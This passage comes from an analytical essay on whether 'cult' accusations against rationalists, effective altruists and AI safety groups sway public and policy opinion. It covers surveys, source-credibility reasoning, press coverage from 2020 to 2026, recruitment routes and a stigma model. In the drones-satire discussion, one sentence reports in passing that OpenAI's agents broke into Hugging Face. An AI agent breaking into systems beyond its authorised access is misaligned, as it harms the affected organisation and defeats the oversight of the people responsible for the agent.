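People who hear the argument at length can react differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed 89 people before and after the Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20 per cent lowered them. The participants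 were volunteers, there was no control group, and some may have been swayed by the mood of the room. Still, Yudkowsky is the person most often accused of leading a cult, and his book evidently does not put off everyone who comes to hear about it.

*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that a national panel of American adults surveyed between 2023 and 2025 rated AI scientists below both climate scientists and scientists in general, mainly because of a belief that AI scientists' work has unintended consequences. That belief might make people more willing to accept a warning from AI scientists. Views of AI scientists also depended much less on politics than views of climate scientists, so in 2025 a partisan label could still change them.

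### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that attaches the word "cult" to an AI safety group and then measures support for a policy, so all the evidence above is indirect. Pfeifer and Olson measured reactions to religious groups. Barnes and colleagues measured belief in medical and climate claims, and the messenger studies did not use the label.

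The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could show everyone the same bill and the same argument for it, and vary only the description of the group behind it: "a research organisation", "an effective altruist organisation", or either of these followed by "which critics have called a cult". They should ask separately about the group's credibility, the danger and the bill, because the experiments on protest and on basic income suggest that opinion on one can change without the others. If about 60 per cent of people initially support the bill, detecting a five-point drop reliably would take roughly 1,500 people for each description. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied both the content and the source of messages about AI's environmental effects in a study of 2,142 Americans, so the method works for neighbouring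 subjects.

Such an experiment would measure the public's reaction. Legislators and their staff, who hear the label from colleagues and lobbyists over months, might react more strongly or hardly at all.

### When it is reasonable to discount a source

Whether the label "cult" should change a listener's judgement is a separate question from whether it does. The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake biting its tail. A dream is an unreliable source, but chemists could test the structure, and it was right. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* mentions a Queensland politician who allegedly called climate change a "semi-religious belief", a description that does not address the temperature record.

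A listener can reasonably discount a claim because of who is making it when they have to take the speaker's word for it. *'Don't Trust That Scientist!'* (2021) says it is unreasonable to reject evolution because a scientist who accepts it is an atheist, but reasonable to be sceptical when a scientist who works for a tobacco company says smoking is harmless. The salary gives that scientist a reason to say so whether or not it is true. Listeners may reasonably discount a researcher's probability of extinction, which they have to take on her word, but not her experiments, which others can repeat.

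Probability theory shows how far the discount should go. A warning is evidence of danger to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a listener starts by thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that a certain danger is real.

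| What the listener thinks of the speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 20% | 4 | 17% |
| Easily alarmed | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7% |
| Would warn whatever the evidence | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5% |

A listener who decides that the speaker belongs to a cult, and would repeat its prophecy whether or not it were true, should return to their starting estimate of 5 per cent but go no lower. The discovery removes a reason to believe in the danger without adding a reason to disbelieve it, so people who move from "they are a cult" to "AI is safe" are making a mistake. They would have a better argument if nobody outside the group had raised the alarm, because the silence of independent experts would then count against the danger, but Hinton and Bengio have raised it. Listeners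 should also not treat ten warnings from people who taught one another as ten independent pieces of evidence, because their errors are correlated.

Only some of the features that people call cultish affect the likelihood ratio: deference to a leader, a salary that depends on alarm, and the pressure that Jessica Taylor described at MIRI against publishing doubts about early dates for advanced AI. Members' diets and sexual arrangements have no obvious bearing on it. Evidence can also raise the ratio. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares. Kokotajlo may be wrong about AI, but it is hard to argue that money motivated his warnings.

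In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Decision-makers should therefore filter out any attack on the character of a person who gives a warning, "unless it bears on the credibility of the advice". His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold could make its seals fail. NASA officials said they were appalled by the warning, the launch went ahead, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at around 1 in 100.

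Any crank could use this principle to demand attention by making the threatened disaster big enough. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is partly circular here, because many of the high numbers come from the communities whose judgement is in question. But the reply also holds for the outsiders' number. The superforecasters' 0.4 per cent for extinction by 2100 is about 40,000 times Price's rough figure for the risk of a serious accident on a single commercial flight, one in ten million. (Price also has a connection to declare, because he founded a Cambridge centre on existential risk with Jaan Tallinn, among others.) His principle supports giving the warnings a hearing, but it is not a guide to which bill a legislator should vote for. A legislator could consistently listen to Yudkowsky and still require much stronger evidence before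 voting to halt AI development.

The same standards apply to critics who have left a group. Thomas and Graham-Hyde describe how scholars of new religions, wanting to be fair to unpopular groups, came to dismiss former members' accounts as "atrocity stories" told for money or revenge. They think this went too far, since current members have biases too. They cite an estimate that only about 0.23 per cent of former members in Britain criticise their old movements publicly, so the critics may not be typical of those who leave, but their accounts can still be accurate. Zoe Curzi's account of who debugged whom at Leverage describes things she saw herself, and other former members could confirm or deny it. When a former effective altruist says that the movement is wrong about AI, the claim isn't about something they witnessed, so listeners should judge it by the argument for it.

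## How the press has covered the communities

Few legislators or voters will meet a rationalist, so most of what they associate with these communities comes from journalists. The dominant story in 2021 was about the blog Slate Star Codex and its supposedly dangerous readers. In 2022 it was about Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud, and in 2023 about the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman. The comparison with a cult became prominent again in 2025. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often news outlets used each label, so any history of the coverage has to rely on selected articles, and the most hostile ones are the easiest to remember.

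### The New York Times and Slate Star Codex

In 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, began work on an article about Slate Star Codex, the blog Scott Alexander then wrote. Alexander writes in *Statement on New York Times Article* that the original pitch was about his early warnings of the coronavirus pandemic. The newspaper also intended to print his full name. Alexander, a psychiatrist, thought it would interfere with treatment if patients could read his daily opinions, and he feared stalkers. He deleted the blog in protest and posted an explanation, which 513,000 people read. By July the press was covering the dispute itself. In the *New Yorker*, *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media* (Lewis-Kraus, 2020) described how Alexander had become a "mascot and martyr".

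Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", appeared in February 2021 and was mainly about politics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson summed up its thesis as the claim that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He half agreed in *A grand anticlimax* (Aaronson, 2021), because some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things, but he judged the benefit worth the risk.

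The most disputed passage concerned Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Murray, who had proposed a link between race and IQ. He then cited a second post, in which Alexander had noted Murray's low opinion of Black people's intelligence. But the first post was about poverty, and in it Alexander agreed with Murray that a guaranteed income would help people who could not retrain. Each of Metz's sentences was defensible alone, but together they suggested that Alexander had agreed with Murray about race, which he had not done in the first post. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* made the same objection and found only thin evidence of a haven for white supremacists.

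Metz also had defenders. Newcomer's *Weekend reading* recounts how its author defended the article, then asked Alexander about screenshots of a 2014 email in which Alexander privately called some claims about racial differences probably partly correct. The man who posted the screenshots said they were "100% real", and Alexander declined to comment. Metz's hint may therefore have been more accurate than the evidence he printed for it suggested.

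Metz's critics also doubted that the blog had much influence. Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* pointed out that technology leaders had supported Black Lives Matter and banned Donald Trump from their platforms. Several of those leaders have since moved towards Trump, though nobody has shown that the blog influenced them. *The Framers and the Framed*, published on The Scholar's Stage, observed that the two sides were arguing about half a dozen separate questions. A reader could think, for example, that the *Times* was right to print Alexander's name but wrong about Murray.

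### FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried

In the summer of 2022, coverage of effective altruism was mostly friendly. *Time* put the movement on its cover in August, and *Fortune* asked whether Sam Bankman-Fried was the next Warren Buffett. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. About $8 billion of customers' money was missing, and he had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use much of it.

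Reporters now used Bankman-Fried to explain effective altruism to readers who had never heard of it. A BBC article, excerpted in *BBC news article on Jeff Bezos, Sam Bankman-Fried and EA*, called him one of the movement's "leading lights" and said its supporters favoured making "pots of money" to give away. An article listed as AllSides' *Effective altruism solved all the problems of capitalism—until it didn't* (2022) called the movement's basic aim laudable but thought the collapse had exposed problems in its philosophy. Both articles made earning to give sound more central than it was, since 80,000 Hours had for years been telling most of its readers to consider other careers.

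Some members had expected harsher coverage than they got. In *EA and SBF on the front page of BBC and it's ok*, one "breathed a sigh of relief" at a BBC article that was only slightly negative and quoted a sympathetic academic at length.

It is still unclear how much the philosophy contributed to the fraud. Days after the collapse, Bankman-Fried told the *Vox* journalist Kelsey Piper, in private messages that she published, that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. At his trial in 2023, his former colleague and girlfriend Caroline Ellison testified that he had thought rules against lying and stealing did not fit his utilitarianism. His messages suggest that the movement mistakenly trusted a cynic, while Ellison's testimony suggests that he took one of its ideas much further than its leaders recommended.

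The more damaging reporting was about those leaders. *Time* reported in March 2023 that former Alameda colleagues had warned several of them about Bankman-Fried's conduct years earlier. That is evidence of bad judgement, whatever Bankman-Fried believed. Members seem to have taken it that way. A commenter in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* cites survey results in which one in three effective altruists had substantially lost trust in the leadership.

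### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Reporters had little other explanation, but two of the four directors who voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures. The investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm owned shares in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. The *Wall Street Journal* headlined its article "How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI". Politico had been reporting that autumn on the movement's influence in Washington, so the explanation was already familiar.

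There was soon evidence against the claim that OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman over safety. Within three days, Emmett Shear, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, wrote that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an outside law firm's review, the firm found that the decision came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

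That May, Toner said Altman had withheld information for years, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that he had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said he had misled directors to try to force her out after she published a paper he disliked. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. In it he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Neither Sutskever nor Murati was known as an effective altruist.

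The main complaint was that Altman had misled the board, and directors with no interest in AI safety also dismiss chief executives for that. Safety was still somewhat relevant, because Toner also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. During the crisis, she reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Few ordinary directors would say that, and her concern about AI may have made her more willing to act.

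### The cult story in 2025

The Zizians gave reporters a group that fitted the popular meaning of "cult" far better than a charity or a company board did. Soon after the Vermont shootout in January 2025, Read predicted in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death* that two to four long features would appear within six months, arguing that someone had to create the story that a streaming service would buy. The *New York Times* covered the group at length in early July, and *WIRED*'s July–August issue carried Ratliff (2025), *Two Violent Years on the Trail of the Zizians*. Ratliff stressed that most of the people involved had begun as idealists. Two popular podcasts also covered the subject, according to *Rationalism and EA on the Behind the Bastards podcast*.

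Metz returned on 4 August with "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion", about Lighthaven and Secular Solstice. SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) criticised him for never mentioning the Zizians and speculated, without offering evidence, that a rationalist might have asked someone at the paper for a favour. SFist reports that in Metz's article the Harvard chaplain Greg Epstein asked how much more cult-like the movement had to get, citing "the billions at stake" and the way its "eccentric vision" was changing people's lives. But wealth and influence are not marks of a cult, and most cults have little of either. Epstein also compared the movement to cultish religions, which he said get people to neglect present problems for "some fantastical future". That comparison is more relevant because it is at least about what members do. In May 2026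 he told Religion News Service that the movement was a more influential religion than most others in the world.

In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting* (2025), Zack M. Davis, a blogger who belongs to the community and often criticises it, challenged Metz about the article. Metz had written of "near-religious" concerns and spoken, in an audio commentary, of an argument based on faith. Davis asked why "concerns" needed an adjective. Metz replied that he wrote for laypeople, who needed to know that nobody could say how present technology would lead to human extinction. Davis cited METR's finding that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Metz answered that trends sometimes stop, and that METR had also found that AI slowed programmers down. The trend has since continued, though it does not show that AI will kill anyone.

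Davis had the stronger argument. Metz had fair grounds for doubt, but he could have reported them without bringing in faith. When Davis pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton was also alarmed and had not got his views from Harry Potter fan fiction, Metz answered that many of Hinton's students disagreed with him. This shows that experts are divided, but it doesn't show that one side is relying on faith.

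In a later letter, published in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, Davis also argued that if hopes of salvation explained the movement's success, Ray Kurzweil would have founded it, since his books promise immortality much more openly. Davis thought Yudkowsky had succeeded because his essays on reasoning made sense to people who already knew science and programming. Metz, who was then writing a book on the subject, replied that other people's positions deserved space too.

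### The critical essays of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about extinction, and several writers tried to explain to a suddenly curious public who was behind such warnings. The software engineer Ian Duncan published *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* on 16 September and a sequel, *Who Owns the Machines?* (Duncan, 2026), a month later. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) is a satire about drones. Gyges followed with the "sex cult" essay in the Very Sane AI newsletter. The movement's quarrel with the White House prompted *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), an attack from the left in *The New Republic*.

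All of these writers mix claims that a reader can check with suggestions that go further.

| Essay | Claims with a checkable basis | Insinuations and leaps |
|---|---|---|
| Duncan, September | The Solstice ceremony; six deaths linked to the Zizians | A path from the rationalists through a blogger who opposes democracy to the vice president's office |
| Duncan, October | The Center for Applied Rationality's admission that it lent legitimacy to a man accused of abuse | Asks who is checking whom "if" a company's researcher is sleeping with an evaluator, without naming such a couple |
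| Greenwood | Polls on Americans' worries about jobs, data centres and scams | Researchers and company staff attend the same orgies, with a link to Gyges's newsletter as the source |
| Gyges | Programmes showing Elon Musk and Yudkowsky at the same two conferences in 2015 | Yudkowsky would risk nuclear war to stop AI research anywhere, though the passage quoted is about large training runs |
| Gyauch-Lewis | The fraud at FTX; a Defense Department post against effective altruism | The Silicon Valley elite backed the movement to justify hoarding wealth |

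The blogger in Duncan's first essay is Curtis Yarvin, and the argument has the same weakness as the Murray passage of 2021. Yarvin did post on the community's forum before he started his own blog, and the investor Peter Thiel was a patron of both him and the rationalists. But Thiel has since called Yudkowsky one of the "legionnaires of the Antichrist", so a shared patron is poor evidence of shared politics. Alexander had also written a 30,000-word condemnation of one of the right-wing figures the *Times* linked him to.

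Greenwood asks readers to imagine that, when drones appeared, America had ignored its aviation engineers and paid recent graduates to study superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. Greenwood's joke has a fair point about priorities, since a regulator who thought only about extinction would neglect the scams and job losses that already worry people. But Greenwood also assumes that AI escaping human control is as absurd as a dog with thumbs, which is what the two sides dispute. The comparison became harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

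The essays argue that a community's history bears on whether it should shape policy, and Duncan makes the case most carefully. Critics had called the first essay one long ad hominem. Duncan replied that the movement makes two claims. One is that its members should be trusted to keep AI safe, which makes looking into their record "a reference check". The other is that AI will probably kill everyone, which Duncan thinks is wrong or wildly overconfident but is willing to argue on its merits. Duncan says extinction by AI, like an asteroid strike, deserves somebody's attention but should not set a civilisation's policy. Duncan thinks improving technology has made the community look prescient, but says people who foresaw in 1995 that the internet would be huge were often wrong about what it would do.

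The distinction is sound, and several of Duncan's critics missed it. But an employer checks the references of a particular applicant. The Center for Applied Rationality's poor response to allegations of abuse is a good reason to doubt the people who ran it, yet Duncan moves from one organisation's mistakes to what "they" are asking to do for everyone else. Duncan also estimates that an engineer who meets 600 colleagues in a decade, each with 600 of their own, has 360,000 colleagues of colleagues, roughly the region's engineering workforce, but admits that this ignores overlap. By the same reasoning, independent oversight would be impossible for any Bay Area industry.

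Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), a Chinese translation of Duncan's first essay, appeared two days after the original. It mistranslated Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", changing the date to the end of the century. A summary at the top also described six deaths linked to the Zizians as at least six homicides that they had caused. The summary was more faithful to Duncan's proposals for compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication and outside supervision, which would be worth having even if nobody in AI safety had ever joined a cult.

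The quarrel over personal attacks also divided Alexander and Steven Pinker, who had backed him against the *Times* in 2020. In October 2026, Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and accused him of attacking people instead of arguments (*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander 2026). Pinker had already denied this in *Quillette* (*An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker 2026), where he accepted that AI is dangerous but thought "doomerism" might make matters worse.

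### Why reporters write about houses and parties

The communities' rituals are easier to report than their technical arguments. A reporter who spends one evening at a Solstice ceremony can describe a choir, dimming chandeliers and a man whispering that humanity won't survive, and an editor can confirm all of it with a few phone calls. It takes pages to explain whether a trained model will pursue goals its makers did not intend, and the experts a reporter calls will contradict one another. Profiles of subcultures also have to show readers why the people in them are interesting, and a researcher with an ordinary home life doesn't help with that.

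Members' jargon makes the technical side needlessly hard to report. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, told an audience of video makers in Berkeley that ordinary people do not talk about "mesa-optimizers", an AI safety term for trained systems that develop goals of their own. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he had learned to say "I think we might all die" to strangers in bars.

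Many insiders avoid reporters. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, Davis told Metz in 2024 that people in the community advised one another not to talk to journalists, or at least not to him. The interview also includes a disputed example of the misrepresentation that sources fear. Metz had written in 2021 that Kelsey Piper thought it could be unfair to discuss both critics and supporters, and wanted him to prove statistically which side was right. Piper told Davis that she had suggested checking survey data to see whether Slate Star Codex led readers to right-wing extremism. Metz replied that he had checked everything with her before publication and that she had objected only afterwards.

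Effective altruist organisations were similarly wary. *EA will likely get more attention soon* acknowledges that most of its writers had sought little or no coverage for years, and that the Centre for Effective Altruism's advice about journalists was "mostly cautionary". *Revisiting EA's media policy* describes how effective altruists at a hotel turned a journalist away at the front door. Its writer suspects that the article's last paragraph replaced a proper look at what the residents were doing. Journalists who cannot see the work will describe the building instead, and members who read the coverage become even less willing to let journalists in.

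Members disagree about whether this portrayal is false. One contributor to *Stereotyping EAs as weird* protested that all the coverage seemed to be like this, while another conceded that effective altruists are weird by most definitions. Reporters from inside the communities can be too close to their subjects. Ozy Brennan got "an unprecedented level of access" for Asterisk's article on rationalist cults, partly because the interviewees included exes and former clients. An outsider would probably have learned less but had fewer friendships to protect.

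### Who pays for the coverage

Critics also complain that AI safety's donors buy favourable coverage. The *New York Post*'s article on 80 journalists made a version of this complaint. The best-known programme, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, pays for reporters to work in established newsrooms, and its donors have included Coefficient Giving. Tarbell says donors have no control over what its fellows write. That answers the charge that donors dictate stories, but by paying for more AI reporters they still affect how much attention AI gets.

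The Bankman-Fried family's foundation had given or promised money to *ProPublica*, *The Intercept* and the section of *Vox* where Piper worked, but Piper still published Bankman-Fried's messages, which were among the most damaging things anyone printed about him. One case can't show that grants never influence reporters, and it is easier to expose a donor who is already bankrupt.

Online creators have fewer editors to protect them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 on the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme whose members had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society, though they could cover workplace automation instead of extinction. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety charity, had funded 30 media projects since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total for the videos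 on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

Sponsors that pay for coverage of a subject do not always get the conclusion they want. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. But viewers of a video called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You" are watching advocacy, and they should be told who paid for it.

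The AI industry spends heavily on persuasion too. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, has started a political committee, and Meta and OpenAI back others. News organisations also have commercial ties to AI companies. The *Washington Post*, for example, has a content partnership with OpenAI. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability, told the Inquirer that money for the opposing camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

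## Recruitment and attempts to shed the label

A student deciding whether to apply for an AI safety fellowship may well have read one of these articles. If bad publicity puts such students off, it changes who works on AI safety, as well as what legislators think of those already in the field.

### The ways in

The older recruitment routes rely on reading. Many people found LessWrong through a link to a single essay or through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which is free online. Readers can finish the novel without meeting a rationalist, but donors have also promoted it. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist grant-maker, awarded $28,000 to give printed copies to winners of mathematics olympiads.

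University groups recruit in person. A typical group runs a reading course of several weeks, which organisers call a fellowship, then encourages graduates to attend a conference. The Centre for Effective Altruism counted about 700 graduates of such courses in 2025 at groups it supports lightly and another 235 at groups in a more intensive pilot. Its own online courses had 769 graduates. Students who want to act on what they have read can get free career advice from 80,000 Hours.

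Paid fellowships are probably now the most important route into AI safety for researchers. MATS, the best known, offered a ten-week programme in autumn 2026 with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several non-profits. Fellows received $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. People who can't leave a job or a degree can join SPAR, a part-time remote programme. *SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) lists more than 130 projects for that spring. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, teaches introductory courses online.

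### Which routes look like proselytising

Critics object most to the university groups and the career advice, because organisers seek out young people, sometimes still at school, give them free books by the movement's leaders and may pay for their travel to events. The same organisers then advise them on which job to take, where to donate and how to spend their free time. Torres titles one section of the September essay "EA Televangelists".

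Some of the movement's language and practices make its outreach look like cult recruitment, though businesses use similar methods. CEA sorts people into tiers that run from "Exploring EA" to "Actualizing Impact", and sets growth targets for each tier. Pivotal, another research fellowship, pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a successful applicant. Software companies also pay staff for referrals, marketing departments commonly use funnels, and consulting firms give students dinners without being accused of proselytizing.

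Recruiters' honesty is a better test of whether a group is a cult than their enthusiasm. The Unification Church became notorious in the 1970s partly because recruiters in northern California invited travellers to dinner without telling them the church was behind the invitation. Even so, when the sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than 1,000 people who had attended the church's workshops around London in 1979, about 90 per cent did not join. CEA's figures also suggest that most people who show interest go no further. In 2025 it counted 58,000 people at the exploring stage or beyond, and about 2,700 in jobs it considers high-impact.

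A student who joins a group with "effective altruism" on its posters knows roughly what it is, or can look it up. This defence against the charge of deceptive recruitment is weaker for the groups that have removed the name to escape its bad reputation.

### How stigma can strengthen a group

A bad reputation should make recruitment harder, but it can also make a group more devoted. The economist Laurence Iannaccone explained how in "Sacrifice and Stigma" (1992) and "Why Strict Churches Are Strong" (1994). He wanted to know why churches that forbid drinking, prescribe odd clothes or restrict friendships are often better attended than relaxed ones.

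His answer starts from the fact that much of what people get from a church comes from its other members. Singing, friendship and help in a crisis are better when the other members are enthusiastic. Someone who comes only at Christmas enjoys all this but contributes little, which makes it worse for everyone. A church cannot measure sincerity and so cannot penalize the lack of it directly, but it can demand something that embarrasses members in front of outsiders. This is hardest on people whose lives are mainly outside the church, so they leave. Those who stay find outside pastimes less attractive and put more time into the group.

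Suppose each member receives a benefit of 10 times the group's average effort, and life outside the group is worth 0. Committed members put in an effort of 1, which lowers their payoff by 4. Casual members put in 0.2, which lowers their payoff by 0.5. The group begins with equal numbers of each. A stigma then lowers the payoff of casual members by 6 and that of committed members by 1.

| Situation | Average effort | Benefit to each member | Committed member's net gain | Casual member's net gain |
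|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix, no stigma | 0.6 | 6 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 |
| Stigma arrives, nobody has left | 0.6 | 6 | 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 | 6 − 0.5 − 6 = −0.5 |
| Casual members have left | 1 | 10 | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 | 0, outside the group |

Casual members now do better outside, so they go. The committed gain more from belonging than they did when the group was respectable.

The group may still achieve less. If it began with 100 people, its total effort falls from 60 to 50 when the casual members leave. That loss matters more to a movement that wants to change the world than to a group that wants good singing. The group's views also become less representative. If the committed members put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30 per cent and the casual members put it at 10, the group's average rises from 20 to 30 per cent when the casual members leave, even though nobody has changed their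 mind.

This outcome depends on the stigma being severe and lasting. A group made up only of committed people is a better group, so a casual member who came back would gain 10 − 0.5 − 6 = 3.5. If people can return freely, casual members will gradually do so until they make up about 44 per cent of the group. The committed will then gain only 1.5 each, less than they had before the stigma. To keep casual members out for good, the stigma would have to reduce their gain by more than 9.5. A milder stigma that they would tolerate makes everyone worse off.

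Another reason to doubt that the model applies here is that effective altruism and AI safety are mostly secular. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested a related theory in 2003 on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Religious communes that demanded more sacrifices lasted longer, but among secular communes the number of sacrifices made no clear difference.

### What the public thinks of effective altruism

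A stigma can work as Iannaccone described only if people know about it, and most Americans have never heard of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, has repeatedly surveyed them and found that many claim to know the term because they recognise the two words in it. In its 2025 survey, 8 per cent also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. The researchers therefore asked people to explain effective altruism in their own words and judged the answers.

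Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes the first survey below, which took place about seven months before FTX collapsed. The comparison with YouGov comes from *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, and the 2024 figures come from *Pulse 2024*.

| Survey of US adults | People asked | Claimed to know effective altruism | Knew it after checks | Opinion among those who knew it |
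|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 2.6% | Mostly positive |
| YouGov, 2023 | 1,000 | 22% | No checks | 81% approved, among those who claimed to know it |
| October 2023 | Not stated | 16% | 1–3% | Mostly positive |
| July–September 2024 | 4,890 | About as many as in 2025 | About as many as in 2025 | 51–70% positive, 22–38% negative |
| February–April 2025 | About 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | 65–70% positive, 20–28% negative |

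The ranges in the last column depend on how strictly the researchers judged the explanations. Under the strict standard, positive opinion appears to have risen from 51 per cent in 2024 to around two-thirds in 2025. But one per cent of 5,600 people is only 56, so either figure could be off by more than ten percentage points. Rethink Priorities found no reliable change.

FTX hurt the movement's reputation among people who had heard of both. In 2025 they rated effective altruism about one point lower than people who knew the movement but not the exchange. Some of that gap may reflect other differences between people who follow financial scandals and people who don't. The effect on national opinion was small because few people had heard of both. Memory of FTX is also fading. In early 2025, 16 per cent of Americans recognised the name, three percentage points fewer than in the previous summer.

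The researchers also read a short description of effective altruism to people who had never heard of it. In 2025, 57 per cent liked it (down from 64 per cent in 2024), 36 per cent were neutral and 7 per cent disliked it. The fall was greatest among Republicans, who were already the least favourable. The description mentioned evidence, charity and poverty but not luxury housing or polyamory, so the results reflect reactions to the ideas at their most presentable. Even so, the figures show little sign of widespread popular stigma.

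### Whether the half-hearted left

FTX's collapse had a much larger effect inside the movement. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* analyses responses from 951 members who rated their satisfaction with the movement before and after the crisis. Satisfaction fell for 43 per cent and rose for 4 per cent. In the same December 2022 survey, 38 per cent said they had become less likely to associate with effective altruism.

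Casual interest dropped sharply after FTX collapsed. The movement's newsletter had been gaining about 290 subscribers a month, but it lost about 150 a month in the ten months after the collapse. New pledges to give away a tenth of one's income fell by about 70 per cent. 80,000 Hours reported no large change in its figures. This roughly fits Iannaccone's model, in which the people at the edge leave first. But FTX's foundation had also been paying for outreach, and that funding ended in the same month, so some of the decline would have happened without any stigma.

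Other evidence contradicts the model. Satisfaction fell about as much among highly engaged members as among the rest, and the highly engaged, who had been closer to the people who vouched for Bankman-Fried, worried more about the leaders. A scandal can embarrass members in front of outsiders, which is what Iannaccone meant by stigma. Members can also learn something bad about their own group from it, which drives away committed people too.

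The casual members were coming back by 2025. CEA reports that participation in its programmes grew by 20 to 25 per cent that year, after two years of moderate decline.

| People counted by CEA | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the ideas, for instance by reading three or more pages of its website | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Taking part repeatedly, for instance in a course or regional conference | 8,000 | 10,000 |
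| Starting to act on the ideas, mainly attendance at its selective conferences | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| In jobs CEA considers high-impact | about 2,250 | about 2,700, partly extrapolated |
| Reading at least 20 posts on its forum and writing something | 1,809 | 1,798 |

The number of active forum users was flat, while attendance at one kind of introductory event more than doubled. Recent recruits are also a more varied group than earlier ones. CEA chose these measures and set its own targets, and it measures participation in its programmes, not the size of the movement. Still, the pattern is fairly clearly the reverse of a movement reduced to its zealots, which would have busy regulars and few newcomers.

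Donations recovered as well. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that they rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to about $2 billion in 2025. Another estimate of the growth is closer to 40 per cent. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, said his organisation had "more than recovered" from FTX. But a few people made rich by AI can raise a total like this by themselves, so the increase is weak evidence of the movement's popularity.

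Some early supporters did not return. One recalls, in *The sad decline of effective altruism*, finding Giving What We Can in the late 2000s, when the movement meant giving money to the best charities for very poor people. The essay criticizes the movement for since becoming "entangled with cults" and wasting years on dead ends. If many people like the essayist have left, those who remain will be more worried about AI on average, as in the worked example. No survey has followed enough leavers to estimate how many there are.

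### Whether researchers and policy staff stayed away

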